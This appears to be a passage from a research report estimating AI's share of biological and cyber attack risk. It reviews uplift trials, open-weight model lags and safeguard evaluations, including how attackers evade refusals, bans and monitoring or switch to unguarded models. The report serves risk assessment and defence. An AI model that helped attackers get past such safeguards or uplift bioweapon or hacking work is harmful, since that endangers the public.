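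Two of the six quantities, the chance that a release takes off and the number of deaths, multiply the risk equally with and without AI, so they cancel out of the share. Halving the average death toll would halve the expected deaths and leave the share at 86%. The share depends on how much AI changes each group's ability and intent, and on how much of the risk came from experts to begin with. In the baseline, biology PhDs account for three quarters of the risk, and AI only doubles their chance of making a virus, while it multiplies STEM graduates' chance by 11.

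The next table changes some of Righetti's inputs and keeps the rest at their central values.

| Change | Yearly risk without AI | Yearly risk with AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15% | 1.1% | 86% |
| AI doesn't increase intent | 0.15% | 0.68% | 77% |
| AI changes only STEM graduates' ability | 0.15% | 0.47% | 67% |
| Biology PhDs are ten times likelier to try | 1.2% | 3.2% | 63% |
| Biology PhDs are ten times less likely to try | 0.05% | 0.92% | 95% |
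| Everyone except biology PhDs is 30 times less likely to try | 0.12% | 0.26% | 55% |

The 67% share follows most directly from the imagined trial, which measures only the ability of STEM graduates. The other 19 points come from guesses about what the same AI would do for other people and for everyone's motivation. These guesses are reasonable, but no trial of this kind could confirm them.

The two rows about biology PhDs cover the range Righetti considers plausible for their intent. The last row comes from an appendix to the same study, which concludes that about one person in a billion would seriously try in a given year, with a range from one in 50 million to one in 5 billion. The model's figure for STEM graduates, one in 33 million, is 30 times higher than the appendix's central estimate and lies outside its range. An error may explain part of the gap. The main text gives the rate of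 presidential assassination plots as 32 per 400 million people a year, whereas the appendix gives one per 400 million. The appendix must be right, because the 32 plots are spread over nearly 80 years and about 175 million adults.

Intent matters more when ability is high, because the two multiply. In Righetti's model, raising only STEM graduates' success rate to 10% gives fewer than 10,000 expected deaths a year. Raising only their intent to one in a million gives fewer than 33,000, and making both changes gives more than 100,000.

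Righetti also considers an AI that can help discover new viruses. The annual probability then rises slightly further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths reach 52,000 because the epidemics are worse. AI would account for 88% of the probability and 96% of the expected deaths.

### What the reviewers thought

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters read a draft of the study and made their own estimate of every quantity. Their median probability was 0.1% a year without AI and 0.6% with it (90% range 0.1% to 3.3%), which makes AI's share 83%. Their median for expected deaths was 2,000 without AI and 8,000 with it, a share of 75%. The reviewers had seen Righetti's numbers before giving their own, so the similarity between the two sets of estimates is only weak support for Righetti's.

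The results differ for the six experts alone. Their median probability rose from 0.2% to 0.6%, a share of 67%, while their median for deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000, a share of 29%. The 29% may not match any single expert's view, because the two medians can come from different people. Suppose one expert's estimate went from 1,000 to 10,000, another's from 5,000 to 6,000, and a third's stayed at 7,000. The medians would be 5,000 and 7,000, although the three experts would put AI's share at 90%, 17% and zero.

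In their written comments, reviewers disagreed on the points that most affect AI's share. Four argued that people with technical degrees are less likely to become radicalized, and two argued the opposite. One reviewer expected attacks by molecular biologists to do 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as attacks by STEM graduates, whereas Righetti assumes the same average death toll for every group's attacks. If attacks by biology PhDs killed 100 times as many people as all others, AI's share of the deaths would fall to 52%. Another reviewer didn't expect AI to solve a lone actor's technical problems at all.

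### The rest of biological risk

Righetti chose to study lone actors partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves AI the most room to help them. AI's share of the risk is therefore probably higher for them than for better-equipped attackers.

The maximum share of the risk that AI can account for depends on how likely an attacker is to succeed without it. One expert panel that Righetti cites gave novices a 0–5% chance of success and somewhat capable groups 40–50%. If a group already succeeds 45% of the time, AI can at most raise that to 100%, so its share of the risk can't exceed 55%. For a novice with a 1% chance, the limit is 99%. For a state that can already make the virus it wants, the limit is close to zero. These limits apply only to technical success. AI could also lead more groups to try or help a state design a worse weapon.

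The risk these groups and states add is hard to measure. The Soviet Union spent an estimated $35 billion on biological weapons. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which had too many members working on weapons to count as a lone actor, spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction and turned to sarin, a nerve gas, after its biological attempts failed. This spending shows only how seriously they took such weapons, and Righetti gives no probability for an attack by a group or a state.

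Agents that don't spread between people usually kill far fewer people than those that do. Righetti calculates that it would take more than ten attacks a year with such agents, each killing over 100 people, to reach 1,000 expected deaths. The exception is anthrax on a military scale. In 1993 the US Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a large release over Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people. That would take about 20,000 times as much anthrax as the 2001 letters contained, which is probably too much for a lone actor but not for a well-funded group. A 0.2% yearly chance of an attack that killed a million people would add 2,000 expected deaths a year, as many as the lone-actor baseline.

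Laboratory accidents may be the largest pathway outside the model. Some researchers believe that the 1977 flu pandemic began with a laboratory accident or a failed vaccine trial, though this is disputed. If it did, one such epidemic occurred in the 50 years from 1970 to 2019, a rate of 2% a year, which is 13 times Righetti's baseline for lone actors. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on a single event, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.05% to 11% a year.

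Including accidents in the total risk changes AI's share a great deal. In the scenario, AI adds 0.9 percentage points to the yearly risk from lone actors. If accidents add another 2 points and AI doesn't affect them, AI's share of the combined risk is 0.9 / 3.05, or 30%. The share would be 82% at the low end of the interval for accidents and 7% at the high end. Forecasters in a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute put the baseline risk of human-caused epidemics, including accidents, at about 0.3% a year, which would make AI's share 75%.

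AI's share of the risk is smaller still when natural epidemics are counted. The guidance Righetti gave reviewers puts the yearly chance of a pandemic the size of COVID-19 at about 1%, with 30 million deaths, or 300,000 expected deaths a year. The extra 0.9 percentage points of risk from AI, at an average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, would add 22,500 expected deaths a year. That is about 7% of the expected deaths from lone attackers and COVID-sized natural pandemics combined.

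## What do experiments show about how much AI helps an attacker?

Righetti's estimate of AI's share of biological risk starts from an imagined experiment in which AI enables an extra 10% of STEM graduates to make a virus. Researchers have run real experiments of this kind, in hacking as well as biology. In the two largest, AI models from 2025 gave people little measurable help with completing a whole task. Models from 2026 have solved the hacking tasks almost unaided, but researchers don't yet know how much they would help a beginner in a laboratory.

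### How an uplift study works

Uplift is how much AI improves an actor's success, speed or reach beyond what other available tools allow. A human uplift study measures it with a randomized trial. Researchers recruit volunteers who resemble the attackers they worry about and assign each one to a group with AI or a group without it. The group without AI gets what an attacker would otherwise use, normally the internet with chatbots blocked. Without this group, researchers couldn't tell whether people would have done just as well with a search engine.

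Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus or rob a company, so they set a harmless task that needs similar skills. They decide in advance what counts as success so that they can't later choose a measure that makes the results look better. Ideally, the people who judge the results don't know which volunteers had access to AI.

The first biology studies tested only planning. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviews four of them. In 2023, small groups of students used chatbots to plan an attack, with no comparison group. The research institute RAND then randomly assigned 45 people to plan with or without AI, and OpenAI ran a similar study with 100 people, half of them biology PhDs. Neither study found a statistically significant benefit. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but didn't publish full statistics.

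### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest hands-on trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks. Most participants were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions.

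The tasks imitated the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but with harmless materials and a virus that doesn't cause disease. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, so they had to find out how to do each task and which supplies to request from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing the virus. Four people with AI and five people without it did so. In the table, a risk ratio above 1 means the group with AI did better.

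| Task | Internet only | With AI | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

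Every interval includes 1, so no single result rules out zero effect. The strongest evidence of a benefit was in growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference in cell growing reached statistical significance (80% against 63%). But Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes it more likely that at least one difference would be statistically significant by chance.

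The trial could easily have missed a real effect, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 17%.

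The trial's 95% interval for the difference in completion runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. The extra 10% in Righetti's scenario is outside that range, which is some evidence that mid-2025 models didn't meet the condition. (Righetti is also one of the trial's senior authors.) The comparison is loose because the scenario is about graduates and allows three months instead of the trial's eight weeks.

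Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that AI helps at all. They also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of those steps, the share of people who reached the step was larger in the AI group than in the comparison group. I would put more weight on this pattern than on the result for any single task, though getting further toward making a virus doesn't mean that a person can make one.

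### Why better answers didn't produce more viruses

The same generation of models helped a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5% with only the internet to 17% with AI, or 3.4-fold. They report that people with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds.

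Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI scored 28% on a test of practical virology, compared with 5% for novices without it and 22% for experts who had only the internet. The exception was a long virology design task, on which novices with AI and those without it did about equally well. The researchers had given everyone the key paper for that task, so AI may have had less to add. They also left out part of the instructions by mistake, which makes this result harder to interpret.

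One explanation for the gap between on-screen and laboratory results is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. A video can show what a healthy cell culture looks like, which is hard to learn from text.

Bad advice was another cause. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reexamined the cloning task using chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right pieces of DNA, but many of them had also requested wrong pieces and then used those. Only 29 people used a method and a combination of pieces that could have worked in their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part was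 therefore up to 41%, not the 21% that the original figures implied.

Choosing the pieces is a purely computational problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. If better advice had enabled all 60 people who requested materials to reach the hands-on part with a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, the AI group would have had about 25 successes. That is a success rate of 32%, compared with 18% for the internet group. The 32% is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

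### The hacking trial

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned a similar trial for cyberattacks. The RAND study *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) tested 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Some were novices and others had technical backgrounds, including some experience in cybersecurity. Half got AI tools such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half worked without AI.

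Participants had eight hours to attack practice systems in three "attack chains," each a series of challenges that lead from the first step of an intrusion to the last. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The estimated gains in completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant.

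An 18-point gain would matter a lot if it were real, but it is hard to confirm with small groups. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40% of 40 novices completed a task without AI and 58% of another 40 completed it with AI. The 95% interval for the gain would run from about −4 to 40 points, so the result would be compatible with AI giving no help or doubling the completion rate.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give people basic skills, motivation or both. If so, AI may help partly by keeping beginners from giving up. In the laboratory trial, about as many people dropped out with AI (13) as without it (12), but participants, unlike attackers, were paid by the hour to attend.

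Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences were not significant either. They may understate the effect, because comparing only finishers leaves out slow people who failed without AI but includes similar people who finished with it.

Other evidence suggests that experts gain more than novices. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a hacking competition in which 120 teams used AI agents, which can carry out tasks themselves, and 958 teams didn't. Teams with AI completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as teams without it. Among elite teams, the ratio was up to 4.1, while less skilled teams did worse with AI. Teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so the elite teams that used it may have been stronger to begin with. It is still unclear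 who gains most, which matters because experts already do more damage than novices.

In June 2026, a month after publishing the trial, RAND showed that the trial's results were already out of date. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their prompts and intervened only to deal with programs that had stopped responding.

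Researchers typed the prompts in this test, which was not a second human trial. But if a simple request is enough, the participants' skill hardly matters. A novice's chance of finishing the harder chains went from almost zero to near certainty, provided the novice can install Claude Code and the model doesn't refuse. Real networks are harder to attack, because nobody was defending the practice systems.

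### What developers test themselves

Few AI developers have published uplift trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) found one at only one of seven developers, Anthropic. That trial gave groups of 8–10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed.

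A more recent trial appears in the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each procedure for 18 critical failures, any one of which would stop it from working.

The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for ten people who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. Even the best procedure contained two critical failures, so none would have worked as written. Counting only working procedures would therefore have shown no uplift, even though the Mythos Preview group made clearly fewer critical failures on average.

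With groups this small, a difference between models can easily be due to chance or to the test conditions. For example, users of the even older Opus 4.5 made 5.6 critical failures, fewer than users of Opus 4.6. But the Opus 4.5 users could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three.

For later models, Anthropic has relied heavily on expert judgment. In its system card for Mythos 5, a more capable model, Anthropic judged that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors." *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably couldn't replace the experts needed for a new kind of weapon. But it criticized Anthropic for basing this conclusion on subjective ratings from possibly fewer than ten experts, and for not having a third party check the biological and chemical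 results.

### How small gains compound

An attack can require many steps, and AI may help with some more than others. Suppose an attack has five steps, and an attacker without AI has a 50% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. If AI raises the chance at each step to 60%, the chance of completing all five rises to 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. Increasing the chance at each step by a fifth therefore makes the whole attack about 2.5 times as likely to succeed.

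A trial the size of Hong and colleagues' would detect a rise in the success rate on a single task from 50% to 60% only about a third of the time. Detecting it 90% of the time would take roughly 420 people in each group. A trial can therefore find no significant effect on any task even when AI more than doubles the number of successful attacks.

Bad advice on a single step can also cancel the gain from AI. If AI raises the chance of success from 50% to 60% on each of four steps but lowers it to 24% on the fifth, the chance of completing all five is 0.6⁴ × 0.24, or 3.1%, the same as without AI. The cloning errors in the laboratory trial may have had a similar effect.

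A step that AI doesn't help with can reduce the number of attacks AI adds without changing AI's attributable share. If the attacker also has to obtain a restricted material, and only one in 100 can do so with or without AI, about three out of 10,000 attackers would now succeed without AI and eight with it. AI still multiplies successes by 2.5, so its attributable share among these attackers is still 60%, but it adds only five successful attacks instead of 465. If nobody can obtain the material, AI adds none. A high attributable share therefore doesn't necessarily mean that AI does much harm.

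These calculations assume that success at one step doesn't make success at another more likely, but in the laboratory trial it apparently did. If success at cloning and success at virus production had been independent, about two people in each group would have completed both. At least four did in the AI group and five in the internet group, presumably because the same people tended to do well at both tasks.

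### From a trial to an attributable share

Miettinen's formula, (RR − 1) / RR, converts a risk ratio (RR) into the fraction of AI users' harm that AI added. The laboratory trial's pooled estimate of 1.42 gives 30%. The upper end of its interval gives 62%, while the lower end would mean that AI reduces harm. The 3.4-fold accuracy gain on on-screen tasks gives 71%. The models were all about the same age, so the choice of task alone can more than double the estimated fraction.

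None of these experiments estimates AI's share of real attacks. One reason is that paid students in Boston may differ in persistence, money and willingness to take risks from people who want to start an epidemic. Attackers more skilled than the participants may gain less from AI because they need less help, or more because they can tell good advice from bad. A trial also leaves out people who would attempt an attack only because AI exists.

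The resources available to the comparison group matter just as much. Hong and colleagues blocked email, messaging apps and posting on forums as well as chatbots, so their participants couldn't ask a person for help. A real attacker without AI could, and might do better than the internet group. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview measures uplift against the tools available in 2023. That is a reasonable baseline for AI's total contribution, but it doesn't show what one company's filter prevents, because a blocked attacker in 2026 can use other companies' models.

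Safeguards also differed between the trials. The laboratory trial used models without classifiers, so it comes closer to measuring how much AI could help without safeguards. In the hacking trial, half of the people with AI met refusals, and 40% of those people had to ask at least three more times. Its results therefore measure AI's help after safeguards had reduced it. A trial could separate the effect of AI from the effect of safeguards by comparing three groups (no AI, AI with safeguards and AI without them), but neither study did this.

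Participants may also get less help from a model than it could give. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices who were using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with AI scored 25%. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photo for a model to examine. However, people who used the models more didn't do significantly better at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped. Prompt quality may matter more. According to *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), experts in a live hacking contest wrote prompts with more technical detail, while novices' poor prompts led to errors and failed tasks.

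The laboratory trial also tested less than a whole attack. It supplied the building, equipment and materials, and simplified the cloning. Participants did the tasks separately and never had to combine them into one project. Leaving out difficult steps makes success look easier than it is, but it could make AI's contribution look either larger or smaller, because AI might help a lot with planning a project or buying equipment and very little with avoiding the police.

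The age of the models is the hardest problem to fix. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out six months later. The hacking trial ended in January 2026, and its results came out in May. By then, AISI was testing models that could complete entire simulated network attacks alone. Mythos Preview completed the simulation that Anterola and colleagues rely on, and in three of ten attempts it also completed a second one that no model had solved before.

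### Is the evidence on biology still immature?

In 2024, Peppin and colleagues argued that research on AI and biological risk was at an early stage, often speculative, and too weak to support popular fears. They pointed to small samples and missing details, and noted that the same contractor had been involved in three of the four planning studies. They also argued that an attacker needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as information. No study had tested whether a better plan led to greater success at these later stages, and they recommended studying every stage of an attack.

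Their criticism of the methods was sound, but they also concluded that the chatbots of the time didn't meaningfully increase the risk of an attack. Studies that find no significant effect don't establish that, especially studies as small as the ones they criticized.

The opposing view is that null results from old models are weak evidence about new ones. Anthropic has argued that the risk deserves priority, even though models can't yet do expert science on their own, because the potential consequences are so severe and AI's contribution is increasingly plausible. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that laboratory inexperience doesn't offer much protection, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. The laboratory trial gives their argument some support, since more than half of the people without AI taught themselves to grow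 human cells, a task that experts had thought people needed a mentor to learn.

Newer evidence contradicts the claim that chatbots add nothing to what is on the internet. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people without AI did far worse than people with it, even though they had ample time to search. Peppin and colleagues' argument about the later stages has held up better, because when researchers tested hands-on work, most of the advantage seen in on-screen tasks disappeared, at least with mid-2025 models.

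For hacking, the case against relying on old null results is now very strong, because the same research group reran the same challenges within months and got a completely different result. In biology the case is indirect. Newer models avoid some of the errors that held participants back, but correct advice doesn't guarantee that someone can grow cells, so only another laboratory trial can show how much the improvement helps. The people making the biology case also overlap, since SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, contributed to the on-screen study, the reanalysis of the cloning task and the essay on tacit knowledge. This overlap is a milder version of the problem Peppin and colleagues saw in 2024.

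Automation could make the hands-on stage less of an obstacle. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments on DNA and run the instruments. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare its supplies and fix some equipment failures. Turner notes that the work neither shows that novices could do anything dangerous with such a system nor measures how much it would help them.

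A risk modeler could reasonably assume that mid-2025 models multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical laboratory task by 1 to 2.6. I expect a higher multiplier for 2026 models, but no trial supports a particular number.

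## How much AI-assisted harm can one company's safeguards prevent?

An uplift trial measures how much AI helps an attacker, but one company's safeguard rarely removes all of that help. How much harm the safeguard prevents depends on how much of the harm added by AI involves the company's own models, how much of that the safeguard stops, and how many of the stopped attackers find similar help elsewhere. In the earlier example, these factors reduced an attributable share of 16.7% to coverage of 3.5%. That example used invented inputs, and measured ones are scarce.

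### Which models attackers can use

A company's reports on banned accounts can't show its share of criminal AI use. Anthropic could have banned the same 832 accounts whether Claude handled half of all AI-assisted hacking or a twentieth of it. Threat researchers see a little more; Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), for example, covers misuse of other companies' tools as well as Google's Gemini. But investigators learn about other tools from the cases they happen to find, and an attacker who runs a model privately has no account to ban.

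Skilled groups have good reasons to avoid accounts with AI companies. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google has found China-linked hackers running AI inside cloud systems they had broken into. This gives them the victims' computing power and reduces outside monitoring. If the most damaging groups do this more often than petty fraudsters, models with safeguards account for a smaller share of the harm AI adds than of criminal requests.

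The better the alternatives to a guarded model, the less an attacker loses by switching. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measured this for hacking. The best open-weight model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a long simulated network attack it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

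CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out. But it stressed that the model was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Other estimates of the lag vary with the test. The research organization Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. For hacking alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of six to seven months as of October. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, so the lag on private benchmarks may be closer to what an attacker would experience.

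Price and built-in refusals would deter few attackers from using these models. AISI put the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. The models' own safeguards barely slowed the testers.

A safeguard on a leading model therefore mostly delays harm until open models catch up. Suppose a new closed model makes possible a kind of attack that would do steady damage for two years, and open models catch up after six months. A perfect safeguard on the closed model would prevent a quarter of the damage, or all of it if defenders can fix the underlying weakness within those six months. It would prevent very little of the damage from attacks that open models can already carry out. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser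 into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

### What blocked attackers do next

Some blocked attackers may not switch to a substitute even when one exists. Criminologists call this kind of switching "displacement" and have studied it in ordinary crime. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a crime harder to commit in a particular place or situation. Of 574 observations in those evaluations, 26% showed some displacement and 27% showed the opposite, with crime also falling outside the measure's target. When crime did move to nearby areas, less crime usually moved than was prevented.

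These results are a good reason not to assume that everyone switches. But the 26% figure can't be used as the switching rate in the coverage formula, because it is the fraction of observations with any displacement, not the fraction of offenders who moved. Switching is probably also easier online. A burglar stopped by a better lock has to find another house and risk arrest again, while a fraudster whose request is refused can open another website.

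The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that hosting platforms can take down a downloadable model, which is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though copies stay in circulation. A determined group will find one. This matters because casual and determined attackers do different amounts of harm. Suppose casual attackers make up 95% of the people a filter blocks but account for only 30% of the harm. If 20% of the casual attackers and 90% of the determined ones successfully switch to another model, the filter thwarts 77% of the attackers it blocks but prevents only 31% of their harm.

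Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a mathematical model around this difference. Each group that a company shuts out has a constant chance per year, λ, of getting hold of an adequate substitute. The average wait is then 1/λ years, and the chance of still having no substitute after t years is:

e^(−λt)

The model's baseline uses illustrative values of λ, 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders who lack privileged access, such as the volunteers who maintain open-source software. At these values, adversaries would wait an average of 1.05 years for a substitute and defenders 1.43 years. After a year, 39% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would still have none. If the average wait were six months, which is closer to the measured lag of open models, only 14% would have none after a year.

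An attacker can get a substitute through several routes, including stolen weights, resold access to a hosted model, and a foreign release. The rates for independent routes add together, so if three such routes would each take two years on average, the expected wait for the first to succeed is eight months. Closing one route lengthens that wait to a year.

The model's main result is that withholding an AI system gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage over defenders if the adversaries find substitutes faster. This doesn't mean companies should release everything, because release is irreversible and gives casual attackers nearly the full benefit of a system when they have almost no other route to a comparable one. Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to open weights with minimal restrictions, and finds that each is best under some assumptions.

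One of the four gives selected defenders a head start before public release. This helps only if they deploy their protections before the release date and before adversaries find a substitute. At the baseline rate for adversaries, a given defender has about a 52% chance of meeting both deadlines if the head start lasts six months and deployment takes six months on average, with the same constant-chance assumption.

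People who work on open models disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from them. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls the argument overstated because hospitals can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware crew can.

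### From attacker effort to expected harm

A safeguard can set back even attackers who never switch and eventually get past it by a lot, because getting past it takes time. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, which AISI wrote with Redwood Research and others, uses that time to estimate harm. It covers people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

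The developer starts with the red team's curves, which plot requests fulfilled against time spent. Graders score each answer the red team gets on a scale from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as an answer from the same model without safeguards).

Account bans would interrupt this exercise, so the developer measures their effect separately. The system notifies testers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their time. Another team estimates the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks and regain access, and experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods that the team can't try. If a ban delays an attacker by five days, and the attacker would be banned four times over the whole project, the bans add 20 days.

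The next stage is what the safety case calls an uplift model. Like the cybercrime models, it multiplies attempts, damage per success and the average chance of success. That chance depends on how long each attacker keeps trying, so experts estimate a distribution of how much time attackers are willing to invest. The developer calculates the harm for a world without the assistant, a world with an unguarded assistant and a world with the guarded one. (The printed formula for the world without the assistant uses the success curve for the unguarded one, which must be a slip, since the text defines a separate curve for it.)

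The safeguard is modeled as a delay. If an attacker would need three months with an unguarded assistant to reach a 10% chance of success, and evading the safeguard takes another three months, the attacker would need six months with the guarded assistant to reach the same chance. The table applies this to 100 attempts a year, using invented numbers and assuming that the safeguard doubles the time every piece of work takes.

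| Time invested | Attackers | Success without AI | With unguarded assistant | With guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30 | 1% | 10% | 3% |
| 6 months | 10 | 4% | 20% | 10% |
| Expected successes | | 0.7 | 5.6 | 1.9 |

The safeguard prevents 3.7 of the 5.6 attacks that would otherwise succeed, or 66%, because most people give up before they get an answer. Anyone who kept trying would eventually get one, so a test that counted only whether attackers got through in the end would score the safeguard at zero.

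One of the model's assumptions is that attackers keep sending the same requests in the same order and just spend longer on evasion. According to the safety case, some of its assumptions are false, but a developer can choose them so that they overstate the risk. This is sensible for showing that one assistant adds little harm. But when used to estimate coverage, the assumption about attackers overstates it, because it leaves out those who switch to another AI model.

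Suppose a weaker, unguarded model is also available and gives the three groups success rates of 0.5%, 6% and 14%. Each group would do better with this model than with the guarded assistant, and 3.5 attacks would succeed. The safeguard's coverage would fall from 66% to 38%. The company could truthfully report that its guarded assistant adds no successful attacks, since 3.5 would succeed without it too, but AI as a whole would still account for 2.8 of them.

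The safety case also covers what happens when safeguards fail. In one simulation, a method that defeats all of them becomes public, but the yearly risk takes three months to rise past the acceptable level because attackers still need time to do the work. A developer that can repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would act in time. This reasoning fails for harms that take only a few requests or a few days, which the safety case leaves as an open problem.

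The method is a plan for collecting evidence. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents it as one possible way to connect test results to release decisions, and describes the uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters.

### What release conditions are worth

Anterola and colleagues directly estimate how much harm remains under different kinds of access, without addressing attacker effort. They expect AI to add $67.9 billion a year to cybercrime if anyone can use a model like Claude Mythos Preview through a public interface. They then multiply the amount for each tier of attacker by an exposure factor, which is 1 for public access.

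| Release condition | Multiplier, from least to most skilled attackers | Harm added by AI per year |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 2 for everyone | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 for everyone | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.60 to 0.45 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Company staff only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

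On these figures, safety filters prevent $28.6 billion of harm, which is 42% of the damage AI adds but only 5% of all cybercrime damage. Vetting customers prevents nearly all the damage AI adds, or 12% of all cybercrime damage. In the model, vetting works less well against skilled attackers because they can pose as legitimate customers or use front companies.

Each multiplier is supposed to summarize five things: the fraction of attackers who get access, the fraction of the model's ability they can use, how fast they can use it, how often monitoring misses them, and leakage, such as theft of the weights. The multiplier is the product of the first four, plus leakage. Suppose 5% of attackers pass the vetting and get the model's full ability, limits on use halve their speed, and monitoring misses 40% of them. The product is 0.05 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 1%. If leakage adds 1%, the multiplier rises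 to 2%, and no improvement in vetting or monitoring can bring it below 1%.

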